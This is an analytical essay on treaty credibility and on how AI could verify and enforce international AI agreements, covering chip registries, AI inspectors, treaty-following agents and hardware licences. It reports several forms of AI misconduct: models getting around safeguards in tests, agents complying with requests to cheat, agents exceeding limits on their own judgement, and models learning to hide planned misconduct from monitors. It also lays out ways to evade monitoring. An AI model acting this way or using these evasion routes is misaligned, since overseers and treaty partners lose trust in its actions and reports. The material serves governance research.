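The 1934 treaty on the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay is one of the few that rule out a one-sided exit. The lease runs until both governments agree to end it or the United States abandons the base. Cuba has objected to it since the revolution of 1959, but its objections have had no practical effect because American forces occupy the site. The treaty is durable mainly because the party that benefits from it already holds what it was promised.

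### Why an easy exit can buy a bigger promise

States put many ways to leave into their treaties, even when they want to reassure each other. Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. A state that can leave if a treaty turns out badly will risk signing one with heavier obligations, and more states will sign.

Suppose a government thinks it has an 80% chance of gaining 10 from a treaty and a 20% chance of losing 50 because some future crisis makes compliance painful. If it can never leave, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and it will refuse to sign. If it can leave once the crisis starts and limit the loss to 5, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. Its partner might well prefer this treaty, which will probably last, to having none.

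A right to leave also lets a state quit merely because compliance has become inconvenient, or threaten to quit to extract concessions. Its partners will foresee this and hesitate to spend money or give up weapons in reliance on the treaty. Helfer concludes that negotiators have to make exit hard enough to discourage opportunists, but not so hard that states refuse to sign or cheat instead of leaving. He doubts that negotiators can set this balance precisely.

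An exit clause also does not protect a declining state against a shift in power. In Fearon's problem, a right to withdraw after ten years would let the rising state leave just when it had grown strong enough to demand more, so its promise would not reassure the declining state.

### From the ABM Treaty to New START

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Without them, neither country could hope to start a nuclear war and survive the retaliation, and neither would need to keep building more missiles to overcome the other's defences.

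The treaty had no end date, but Article XV allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to tell the other side what the events were, but it alone decided whether they were extraordinary.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that it hindered defences against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that Bush needed the consent of Congress, but a federal judge dismissed the case, and the United States left in June 2002. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, yet Russia signed a new treaty to reduce deployed warheads in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect. The United States risked less by leaving than it would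 have in Soviet times, because the Soviet Union could have responded with a missile shield of its own, while Russia in 2002 was too weak for an arms race.

New START, signed in 2010, replaced a 1991 treaty and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It ran for ten years from February 2011, and the parties then used the single five-year extension it allowed. Straight Arrow News's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that they exchanged data twice a year and could each make up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

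Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. The treaty had no clause allowing suspension. The United States called the move legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data. By then it could no longer be sure how many weapons Russia had deployed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

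In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American answer (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump asked for a better treaty instead. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months ended, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the two governments were not discussing arms control. In late September, the Kremlin complained that negotiations should already have begun (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

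Official statements became more conciliatory in November, but they set no limits on warheads. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the American ambassador to NATO said all the nuclear powers might one day join a new treaty. Blinova (2026), writing for another Russian state outlet, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

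### What inspection could not prevent

Monitoring helped these treaties considerably while it lasted. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not permit one. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Under New START, inspectors could check declared numbers against actual missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns in a fact sheet that without such information each side may plan for the worst and build more weapons than it needs.

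But inspectors can only report what they see at sites the host lets them enter. They could not make Russia reopen its bases to inspection in 2022. Better inspection would not have prevented the American withdrawal in 2002 or the expiry in 2026, because neither violated a treaty.

Inspection also could not deal with countries outside the agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, argued in February 2026 that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense when the United States faced several, RFE/RL reported. China, whose arsenal was growing, had never been a party. New START did well at detecting breaches, but the governments it was supposed to restrain still decided how to respond to a breach and what would happen to the rules. Verification by AI would improve detection without changing who makes those decisions.

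### Why a victor might tie its own hands

A strong state gives up little by signing a treaty it can easily leave, so weaker states have little reason to be reassured when it signs. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry nevertheless argues in *After Victory* (2001) that institutions can restrain powerful states, and that victors in war sometimes want to be restrained.

The winner of a great war has more power than it will have later. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or use its temporary advantage to build an order that it will still like when the advantage is gone. The third option requires weaker states to consent, and they fear that the winner will either bully or abandon them. So the winner accepts limits on its power by joining institutions in which they have a voice, and in return they accept its leadership without constant coercion.

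Ikenberry's strongest example is the settlement after 1945, when the United States tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and a set of economic institutions. He thinks democracies can make such bargains more credibly because foreigners can watch their debates and because their policies change slowly. But democratic politics can also block a bargain, as it did after the First World War, when the US Senate kept the country out of the League of Nations that President Woodrow Wilson had designed.

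Realists, who hold that power rather than rules governs relations between states, object that an institution too weak to defy its strongest member cannot restrain that member. The end of the ABM Treaty supports their view. Ikenberry replies that an institution becomes harder to leave over time, even for its strongest member, much as Levinson argues about constitutions. NATO members have been able to leave on a year's notice since 1969, but none has done so.

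Even if Ikenberry is right about 1945, his argument depends on the victor expecting its lead to shrink. A state that expected AI to give it a permanent lead would have much less reason to make concessions to win other countries' consent.

### The missing enforcer

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu explains why deals with the powerful fail even when both sides would gain. The title refers to Ronald Coase's argument that if people can bargain freely and enforce their contracts, they will reach an efficient result whoever holds the legal rights at the start. For instance, a polluter and its neighbours will agree on the cheapest remedy and on any payment between them. If politics worked this way, no society would keep a ruinous government for long, because its victims could pay the rulers to change course and still be better off.

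A ruler might take 30 a year from an economy that produces 100. If people were sure that he would not seize more, they would invest, and the economy would produce 150. They could then pay him 40 and keep 110 instead of 70. Everyone would gain, but somebody has to enforce the deal. In a business contract, the state would punish whichever side cheated, but the state is a party to this one. If the ruler keeps his army, he can seize the new factories once they are built, and if he disbands it first, the citizens can stop paying him.

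Acemoglu therefore traces bad policies and institutions to the same commitment problem that Fearon describes between states. Repeated dealings can sometimes replace an enforcer, since a ruler who cheats this year loses next year's payment. This works only while he values the future payments more than what he could seize now. Between states, an enforcer strong enough to discipline a great power would itself be a great power, and someone would have to restrain it too.

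Proposals for machine enforcement aim to fill this gap without creating such a power. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, suggests that states build AI agents that obey their government's instructions except where an action would violate a designated treaty. If such agents did much of a state's military, intelligence and economic work, much of the government's own workforce would refuse to help it cheat. The article calls this a "self-executing" commitment. One proposed use is a promise by leading AI states to share future benefits with countries that have fallen behind, which is close to the bargain Acemoglu's ruler could not make.

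An AI agent that refuses to violate a treaty does not necessarily stop a state from leaving it. An agent built to enforce the ABM Treaty would have blocked a prohibited missile defence in 2001, but by the summer of 2002 the United States had withdrawn and the treaty was no longer in force. To bind a government that wants to leave lawfully, the parties would also have to give up the withdrawal rights that most of them now insist on before they sign.

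## How could AI check that an agreement is being kept?

A party can respond to a breach only if it finds out about it. AI could help with verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, in two ways. It could look for breaches of ordinary promises, such as keeping tanks out of a border zone. It could also check what another state's AI systems and chips are doing, which is harder because a data centre can look the same from outside whether it is forecasting the weather or training a banned model.

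### Ordinary promises

Breaches of ordinary promises often leave traces. Tanks appear in satellite images, arms shipments in port records and secret spending in company accounts. AI systems can search far more of this material than human analysts can, and cross-check sources. If a state declares a weapons factory closed but it still draws full power, an AI system could detect the mismatch and alert an inspector.

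This works only if the trace is distinctive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In the available sample, it found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres have tall cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Electricity records can also be ambiguous, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

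*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a comparison between cloud-computing companies and banks, since regulators can use both to monitor customers. The comparison fails for a state or company that owns its chips, because no intermediary sees how it uses them.

### Four ways to cheat on an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways a state could break rules about AI. It could lie about what it ran on its chips, describe the work truthfully and hope nobody notices that it breaks a rule, run extra, undeclared work on known chips, or build a secret data centre. A state that cheats will choose the route with the lowest risk of being caught, so an inspection system is only about as good as its weakest part. If the system catches 95% of false declarations but only 20% of secret data centres, a careful cheat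 has about a 20% chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle detect all four kinds of cheating, so if one layer failed, the others could still catch them. The proposal covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

| Layer | What it could detect | What the rival might learn | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
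| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and models a chip really used | Very little, unless someone breaks the security | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Very little if sealed devices analyse the traffic, but they must be able to read it | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
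| Power meters and other sensors, plus re-running of declared work | False records and large amounts of undeclared work | Power use, and also code and data unless the re-run happens on a secured computer | The sensors may be simple, but the methods of analysis are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever staff disclose, within agreed limits | Could start soon |
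| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of any breach | Secrets that staff let slip | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any breach, even without the other state's cooperation | Whatever the spies find | Long established |

Chip-based verification relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can then keep a signed record of what the chip runs. No other layer gives such a full view, but this kind of security has often proved vulnerable. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024 alone. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and by Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million chips could cost $120 billion.

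Sensors avoid part of this problem because states can add them to existing chips. Inspectors would use them to check whether a state has declared all its computing. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The state declares its jobs, and the inspectors re-run random pieces to confirm that the jobs happened and took as long as claimed. They then compare the total with the power the chips drew. If this comparison is accurate to within 5%, inspectors could miss up to 360,000 chip-hours, enough to run 500 chips in secret all month. They could rule out a secret project that used most of the data centre, but not a small one.

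The layers based on people need no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and anyone working on a similar project under a treaty might report a breach. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs, which would leave fewer potential witnesses. Automation also affects bans on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can currently advance frontier AI, and that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI takes over the research, inspectors will learn less from monitoring scientists and will have to rely more on monitoring chips.

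### How soon could inspectors start?

Most of these methods work only if inspectors can find the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a low-tech way to track them. Each state registers its AI chips, foreign inspectors visit the data centres to count a random sample, and cameras monitor whether any are removed. They thought a registry could be ready within a year. The main obstacle is political, because a state would have to let its rival's inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings.

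A chip could also prove its rough location remotely. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip has to identify itself with a secret key, however, and a state that extracted the key could have another computer answer instead. Scher and Thiergart expected new chips with good enough protection to take at least two years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods first on American export controls, which would expose their weaknesses before a treaty depended on them.

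A quicker option might be a hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure component on an AI chip that proves how the chip is used or enforces rules about its use. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version for checking a chip's location would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips.

They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are only text, which takes little data. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow only a small amount of data in or out of the group. The group could still answer users' questions, but it would be of little use in a large training run. The inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to any code, and the method needs only minor changes to existing technology.

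These estimates date from November 2024, so the shortest estimated periods have now passed. But in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring known chips as proposed but not finalised.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret data centres the weakest point in any agreement based on chips. They cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and the remaining 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these but would still leave around a million unaccounted for, and 1% of those would be enough to fill a data centre of 10,000 chips.

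They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. The estimate of what satellites can find rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better. But some proposed treaties would need far better detection. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent premature development of superintelligence. It would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a threshold over 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably find.

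Inspectors could more easily follow new chips from the factory, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. Tracking new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing, but it would not find the chips already missing.

Inspection also gets harder over time, because better algorithms and chips allow a smaller data centre to do the same work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. The pause can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from cooperating. But as computing power grows, a country that cheats catches up with the paused frontier sooner, and its rival has less time to respond. Gan estimates that verified safety research on both sides could extend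 cooperation to 25.5 months, and that halving the cost of monitoring could extend it to 31.8 months. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that an inspection system adequate at signing could become inadequate within a few years.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Suppose a treaty bans AI models that can design biological weapons. To prove that its best model complies, a state would have to let its rival test the model and perhaps examine its training data. If the rival managed to copy the model, it would gain a capability the state had spent billions to develop. Showing the rival less would protect the state's secrets but also prove less. Two states that both intend to comply may therefore fail to agree on inspections.

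An AI inspector could ease this trade-off. The two states would put the inspector and the model on a sealed computer after each had examined its hardware and software. The inspector could run any tests, but it could send out only one message, "compliant" or "not compliant". That message contains one bit of information, whereas a large model takes up trillions of bits. The states would then wipe the computer.

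Baker and colleagues compare an AI inspector with a fixed set of tests and with human inspectors. A fixed set of tests also protects secrets, but its designers have to anticipate every way a state might cheat. Human inspectors can follow up on anything suspicious, but they remember what they see. An AI inspector could follow up too, and the states could erase its memory afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested AI models confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but the pilot used hardware security that a determined state could probably break.

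Enough one-word answers can leak secrets. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between a million possibilities, and a rival could choose questions whose individual answers are valuable, such as whether a model uses a particular technique. The inspected state could ask to see the questions first, but it could then prepare its model to pass. Also, if the inspector reports only "not compliant", an honest state has nothing specific to rebut. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could release slightly more information, such as which declaration needs another look.

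### Who inspects the inspector?

Both states need to trust the sealed computer. The state under inspection worries that it might be a spying device, while its rival worries that someone has rigged it to report "compliant". Each could demand that the computer itself be inspected, but would then have to trust whatever carried out that inspection.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rivals could come to trust such a device. They note that people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. To guard against hidden weaknesses, rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. They could also each build a processor to the same specification and have the device lock itself whenever the processors' outputs differ.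 But the mechanism that compares the outputs needs a tamper-proof case that both sides trust. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build its own case and put one inside the other.

Random sampling limits how much the two sides have to take on trust. Each could take apart randomly chosen finished devices in its own laboratory and compare them with the agreed design. If they examine one device in every thousand, and a cheat has tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 altered devices, it is over 99%. But if only one device has been altered, the chance of finding it is 0.1%, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one may be enough to steal a model.

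Another approach is to reduce the number of devices that both sides must trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to analyse the evidence, and the method does not address secret data centres.

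An AI inspector is harder to check than a chip. Engineers can photograph a chip's circuits and compare them with the design, but no one can read through a trained model and list everything it might do. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), by a group of leaders, noted that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests. An AI inspector with similar abilities might also get around its safeguards.

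Each side could build its own AI inspector, and the two could run side by side. If both inspectors must approve, either side can prevent a finding of compliance by building one that always objects. If one approval is enough, a state's own inspector can clear it. When the inspectors disagree, people will have to decide which one to believe. The agreement can work without perfect trust, but only if both sides consider the remaining doubts less dangerous than having no agreement.

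### Why most alarms could be false

Even an honest and accurate inspector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines many events, such as computing jobs, of which 1 in 1,000 is a breach. If it detects 99% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of lawful events, about 91% of its alarms will be false.

| In 100,000 events | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 breaches | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 lawful events | 999 | 98,901 |
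| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. The inspector is rarely wrong about any one event, but lawful events are so much more common than breaches that most alarms are false. The share of real alarms falls as compliance improves, and would be just 1% if only 1 event in 10,000 were a breach.

If every alarm led to an automatic penalty, about ten out of eleven penalties would punish lawful conduct. A state with 1,000 events a year would face about ten false alarms, the first after about five weeks on average. If the penalty allowed the other side to stop complying, the agreement might end within months.

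A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If another equally accurate inspector examined each of the 1,098 alarms, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real breaches but only about 10 of the 999 false alarms. About 91% of the confirmed alarms would then be real. In practice, an unusual but lawful job might well confuse both inspectors, so a check that relies on different evidence, such as interviews with staff, is more useful than a second AI system examining the same data.

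Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response to ambiguous evidence. A state that suspected a breach would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks. It could later ask for a temporary shutdown of the chips involved or impose a partial penalty. If the suspected state refused to cooperate, its refusal would be stronger grounds for suspicion than the original alarm. Parties could safely automate the early steps, which would do little harm to an innocent state. Automatic penalties make sense only for breaches that inspectors can detect with very few false alarms.

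### The position in December 2026

The people building advanced AI have begun to ask for tools of this kind. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. According to the letter, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

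Governments have since endorsed verification in general terms. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the September call published by the President of Finland. The call asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Neither the United States nor China signed it.

Another declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), followed on 9 November. The Dutch text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports a Canadian list of six governments and ten companies, which was still open to new signatories. The United States and China are on neither list, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft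 are on both.

The signatories of the Paris Call named verification as an urgent priority and promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models. The companies agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to keep ways to shut down their models. But the declaration sets no common limits on models or chips and leaves oversight to national authorities. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks teeth. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call commits any state to let another state or an international body inspect its chips or models.

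## How could AI systems enforce an agreement?

Under the constitutions and treaties described so far, people still had to choose whether to respond when a breach was found. Machine enforcement would make the response depend less on that choice. Researchers have proposed enforcing agreements through the AI agents that carry out a state's orders, the chips that AI runs on, penalties that a state sets up against itself, or a separate force that rivals create together.

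A hypothetical agreement makes these designs easier to compare. Two rival states, Norland and Westmark, agree to equal limits on their computing capacity, so each may run at most one million AI chips of a standard type. A few years later, Norland's government decides to switch on another 200,000 chips held in a warehouse.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Ordinary AI agents could make Norland's promise less believable than it would be today. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, who developed the idea of "law-following AI" with others, argues that agents built only to serve their owner will have reasons to break the law for the owner's benefit, so others will find it harder to trust the owner's promises. He imagines two AI companies considering a deal to share profits, one of which has an agent whose goal is to enrich its shareholders. That agent could create a second agent to earn money secretly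 and pay the shareholders directly. Because the money would never pass through the company, the other company would struggle to claim its share, and if it expected this, it would be unlikely to sign.

*Treaty-Following AI* extends the argument to states. Human officials who receive an illegal order may object, leak it to the press, or worry that a later government will prosecute them. An agent whose only goal is to serve its government lacks these reasons to hesitate. The article cites experiments in which people became more dishonest when they delegated tasks to AI agents, and in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat far more often than humans did. An agent might even exceed Norland's share without an order, because it judged that Norland would benefit. Westmark could not easily distinguish this from a deliberate breach and might assume that Norland intended it, so even an honest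 Norland would struggle to reassure Westmark.

A treaty-following agent would obey Norland's government except where an order breached the treaty. If the government told it to bring the 200,000 chips into service, it would first reason through the order in writing. It would find the relevant clause and consider what it could plausibly mean, such as whether a chip on standby counts as running. If the text left doubt, the agent could consult the rulings of a human tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance that the order was a breach and compare this with the risk the treaty allowed. If the treaty allowed a 10% risk and the agent estimated 95%, it would refuse, and it might suggest retiring 200,000 older chips first.

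The agent detects and prevents the breach but does not punish Norland. Humans keep control of the rule because the two states can amend the treaty, the tribunal can reinterpret it, and Norland can leave if the treaty has a withdrawal clause.

Norland's simplest way around the agent is to give the job to someone else. Human engineers could install the chips. If the treaty covered only certain government agents, another department or a private company could use an agent outside the treaty. The states could extend the treaty to every agent operating from their territory, but they would then have to check far more agents. Norland could also divide the work among several agents. One might buy equipment, another arrange the electricity and a third configure the machines, and each could conclude that its own task was lawful.

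An AI agent skilled in legal reasoning might also conclude that the cap does not apply to it, because treaties bind states and it is not a state. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the treaty should name the agents it covers and make each state responsible for what its agents do. It argues that existing law could already support that responsibility, since the state instructs the agents, supplies their computing power and can stop them at any moment. But a government with that much control can also switch off an agent that refuses an order and replace it with one that obeys.

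Westmark therefore has to keep checking that Norland's agents follow the treaty. Their written reasoning is weak evidence, because training that penalises a model for openly planning misconduct can teach it to hide the plan. The article suggests connecting every agent to a certified server, which would compare random samples of the agent's legal judgments with those of an independent AI system.

Parts of this design already exist. AI companies train models to follow written specifications. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The arguments received average to superior scores, though judges found their legal analysis lacking. *Treaty-Following AI* judged the agents of that time too brittle for the job. More capable agents would make fewer mistakes, but they could also invent justifications for a breach that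 no human reviewer would see through.

### Chips that report and chips that enforce

An agent's refusal does not matter if Norland can run the chips without that agent. Hardware-enabled guarantees would put the check in the chips themselves. Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements that use the chips only to verify compliance from agreements in which the chips also enforce a shared set of rules.

In a verification-based agreement, chips give the other side proof of how their owner uses them, but the hardware does not prevent a breach. If Westmark learned that Norland was running 1.2 million chips, Westmark's government would have to decide how to respond, and would most likely abandon the limit too. Aarne and Petrie think tracking chips through the supply chain would be enough for a simple cap on their number. Secure hardware is more useful when a rule concerns what the chips do, such as how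 large a model they may train.

In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would not run a forbidden computation. Norland and Westmark could apply this to their cap through operating licences, which are digital permits that a chip needs to run. Suppose each licence requires both governments' digital signatures, and they have signed one million for each side. Norland's extra 200,000 chips would not start, so nobody would have to discover the breach or be willing to respond to it.

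This binds Norland more tightly than a treaty does. Even if Norland withdrew, its licensed chips would still contain the rule, and Norland could not rewrite it without Westmark's signature. Norland could escape gradually by making chips without the secure component, but Westmark would have time to react.

Some rules are much harder to build into a chip than a numerical limit. A chip in a drone may not be able to detect that it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect workable agreements to combine a few automatic prohibitions with inspections.

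#### Who signs the next update?

The rules would need regular updates, at least to fix security flaws. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a small group of major states must all sign each update. An update expires after a set time, perhaps three months, and chips without a new one then lock. This prevents owners from keeping an old version with weaker rules. To stop one state from using the threat of a lockout against the others, the system could require fewer signatures to extend the current version.

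With only two states, any number of required signatures creates a problem. If an extension needs both signatures, either government can shut down every chip in both countries by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, either government can keep an old rule in force. For example, if the two states agreed to lower the cap to 800,000 chips each, Norland could sign the update but secretly extend the old version for 200,000 chips in a hidden data centre, and tell Westmark that those chips had gone missing in transit. A possible safeguard is to keep each government's signing key inside a secure device that cannot sign two conflicting versions.

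More states could join and decide by supermajority. If seven states had one vote each and an update needed five votes, no single state could block it, but five states could adopt a rule that crippled a sixth state's chips, so major powers would probably demand a veto. Aarne and Petrie also see some value in a power to shut down chips, because a state that was falling behind could use it to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology.

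These disputes could be less dangerous if chips returned to a permanent basic ruleset when an update expired. That ruleset could allow small computations and approved everyday uses. Aarne and Petrie compare this ruleset to a bill of rights, but they expect it to be too difficult to implement in early versions of the technology.

#### Why the stricter chips may be less stable

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would break either kind of agreement. They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let W be the value of winning an unrestricted AI race, r the risk that such a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and p the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. Breaking the agreement pays only if

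W × (1 − r) × p > 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that W, the value of winning relative to keeping the agreement, is at most 1.5 and that r, the risk of catastrophe, is at least 10%. A state would then need at least about a 74% chance of winning for a breach to be worthwhile. If Norland valued computing capacity strictly in proportion to its amount, going from half to all of it would make W equal to 2, and with r at 10%, a 56% chance would be enough. Even with W at 2, Norland would not break the agreement if r were above 50%, even if it were sure to win.

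Verification keeps p close to 50%, because Westmark can abandon the limits as soon as it detects a breach. With W at 2 and r at 10%, breaking the agreement is then worth only 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, so Norland complies. Suppose instead that the chips enforce the cap and Norland secretly finds a software flaw that unlocks its own chips. Westmark's chips would remain restricted, and Norland could lock them completely by refusing to sign their next update. If this raised p to 80%, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.44.

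Aarne and Petrie therefore think that verification alone would probably be more stable, even though it would not directly stop a breach. A breach could, however, start a sudden race, since both sides would already have many unrestricted chips. Enforcement by the chips would be better if a breach lasting only hours could give one side a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025.

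Secure processors and tamper-resistant cases are already on the market, and the confidential model tests in the British pilot are an early prototype of verification. Chips that rivals would trust to enforce a shared set of rules have only been proposed. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

### Penalties that a state sets up against itself

Norland may want to reassure Westmark without giving it a say over Norland's chips. Patell and Guest examine ways the United States could bind itself like this, but they stress that governments are very unlikely to accept the strongest versions today.

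One way to enforce an agreement is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. If the deposit is money, the third party must give it back at some point, and the owner can wait until then to break the promise. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips instead. Norland could keep 300,000 of its million chips in a neutral country and use them over the internet, so it would not need to bring them home. If Norland exceeded its share, the host country could seize or destroy them.

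If Norland switched on its 200,000 extra chips and lost the 300,000 abroad, it would have 900,000 left, so cheating would leave it worse off. If it had hidden 400,000, it would end up with 1.1 million. The deposit therefore has to be larger than any breach that Norland could conceal. The deposit also loses value as technology improves. Once a new chip does the work of ten old ones, 30,000 new chips can replace the entire deposit.

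Norland might also try to take its chips back by force. The host could threaten to destroy them at the first sign of aggression, so Norland would have to attack Westmark and the host at the same time. But the host could also seize the chips when Norland had done nothing wrong, or accept a bribe to ignore a breach, much as the third party in Schelling's house sale could be persuaded to cancel the bet.

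#### Removing the third party

Patell and Guest also describe automatic degradation, in which credible evidence of a breach locks or destroys some of the promiser's own assets. In their example, evidence that the United States had launched a first strike would cut the power to its military data centres. Norland could install a similar switch that would trigger if its chip count passed one million.

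The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a partial precedent. If a participant reported serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, UN sanctions would return after a set period unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The penalty took effect by default, so a veto could not block it. Governments still had to apply the sanctions, whereas a power switch would work without their cooperation.

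It is hard to decide who should be able to cancel the penalty. If Norland can cancel it, Westmark will expect Norland to do so. If nobody can, a faulty sensor could shut down Norland's data centres while Norland was keeping its promise. Westmark would also have a reason to fake evidence of a breach, especially during a crisis.

#### Removing the option

A foreclosure guarantee removes the option of cheating. Norland might provide one by locking its factory equipment so that it could produce only chips that needed a licence from both governments. Aarne and Petrie suggest similar locks for factories that make secure processors, with an international representative authorising any design change. Westmark would still have to check that Norland had no other factory.

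Patell and Guest mainly consider guarantees about AI models and weapons. A state could train its models without the ability to design certain weapons, or train them to refuse to design those weapons even for their own operators. Neither is easy to guarantee. Users often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and a model that cannot design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that help someone else design them. A state could also use its current models to build new ones without the restriction.

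One idea for weapons is "active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. These weapons could fire only in response to an attack, so their owner could not use them to start a war. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and neither side could fool them. The owner might fake an attack to unlock them, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler restriction would be easier to trust. For example, a missile that disabled itself over the rival's territory would only need to track its own location.

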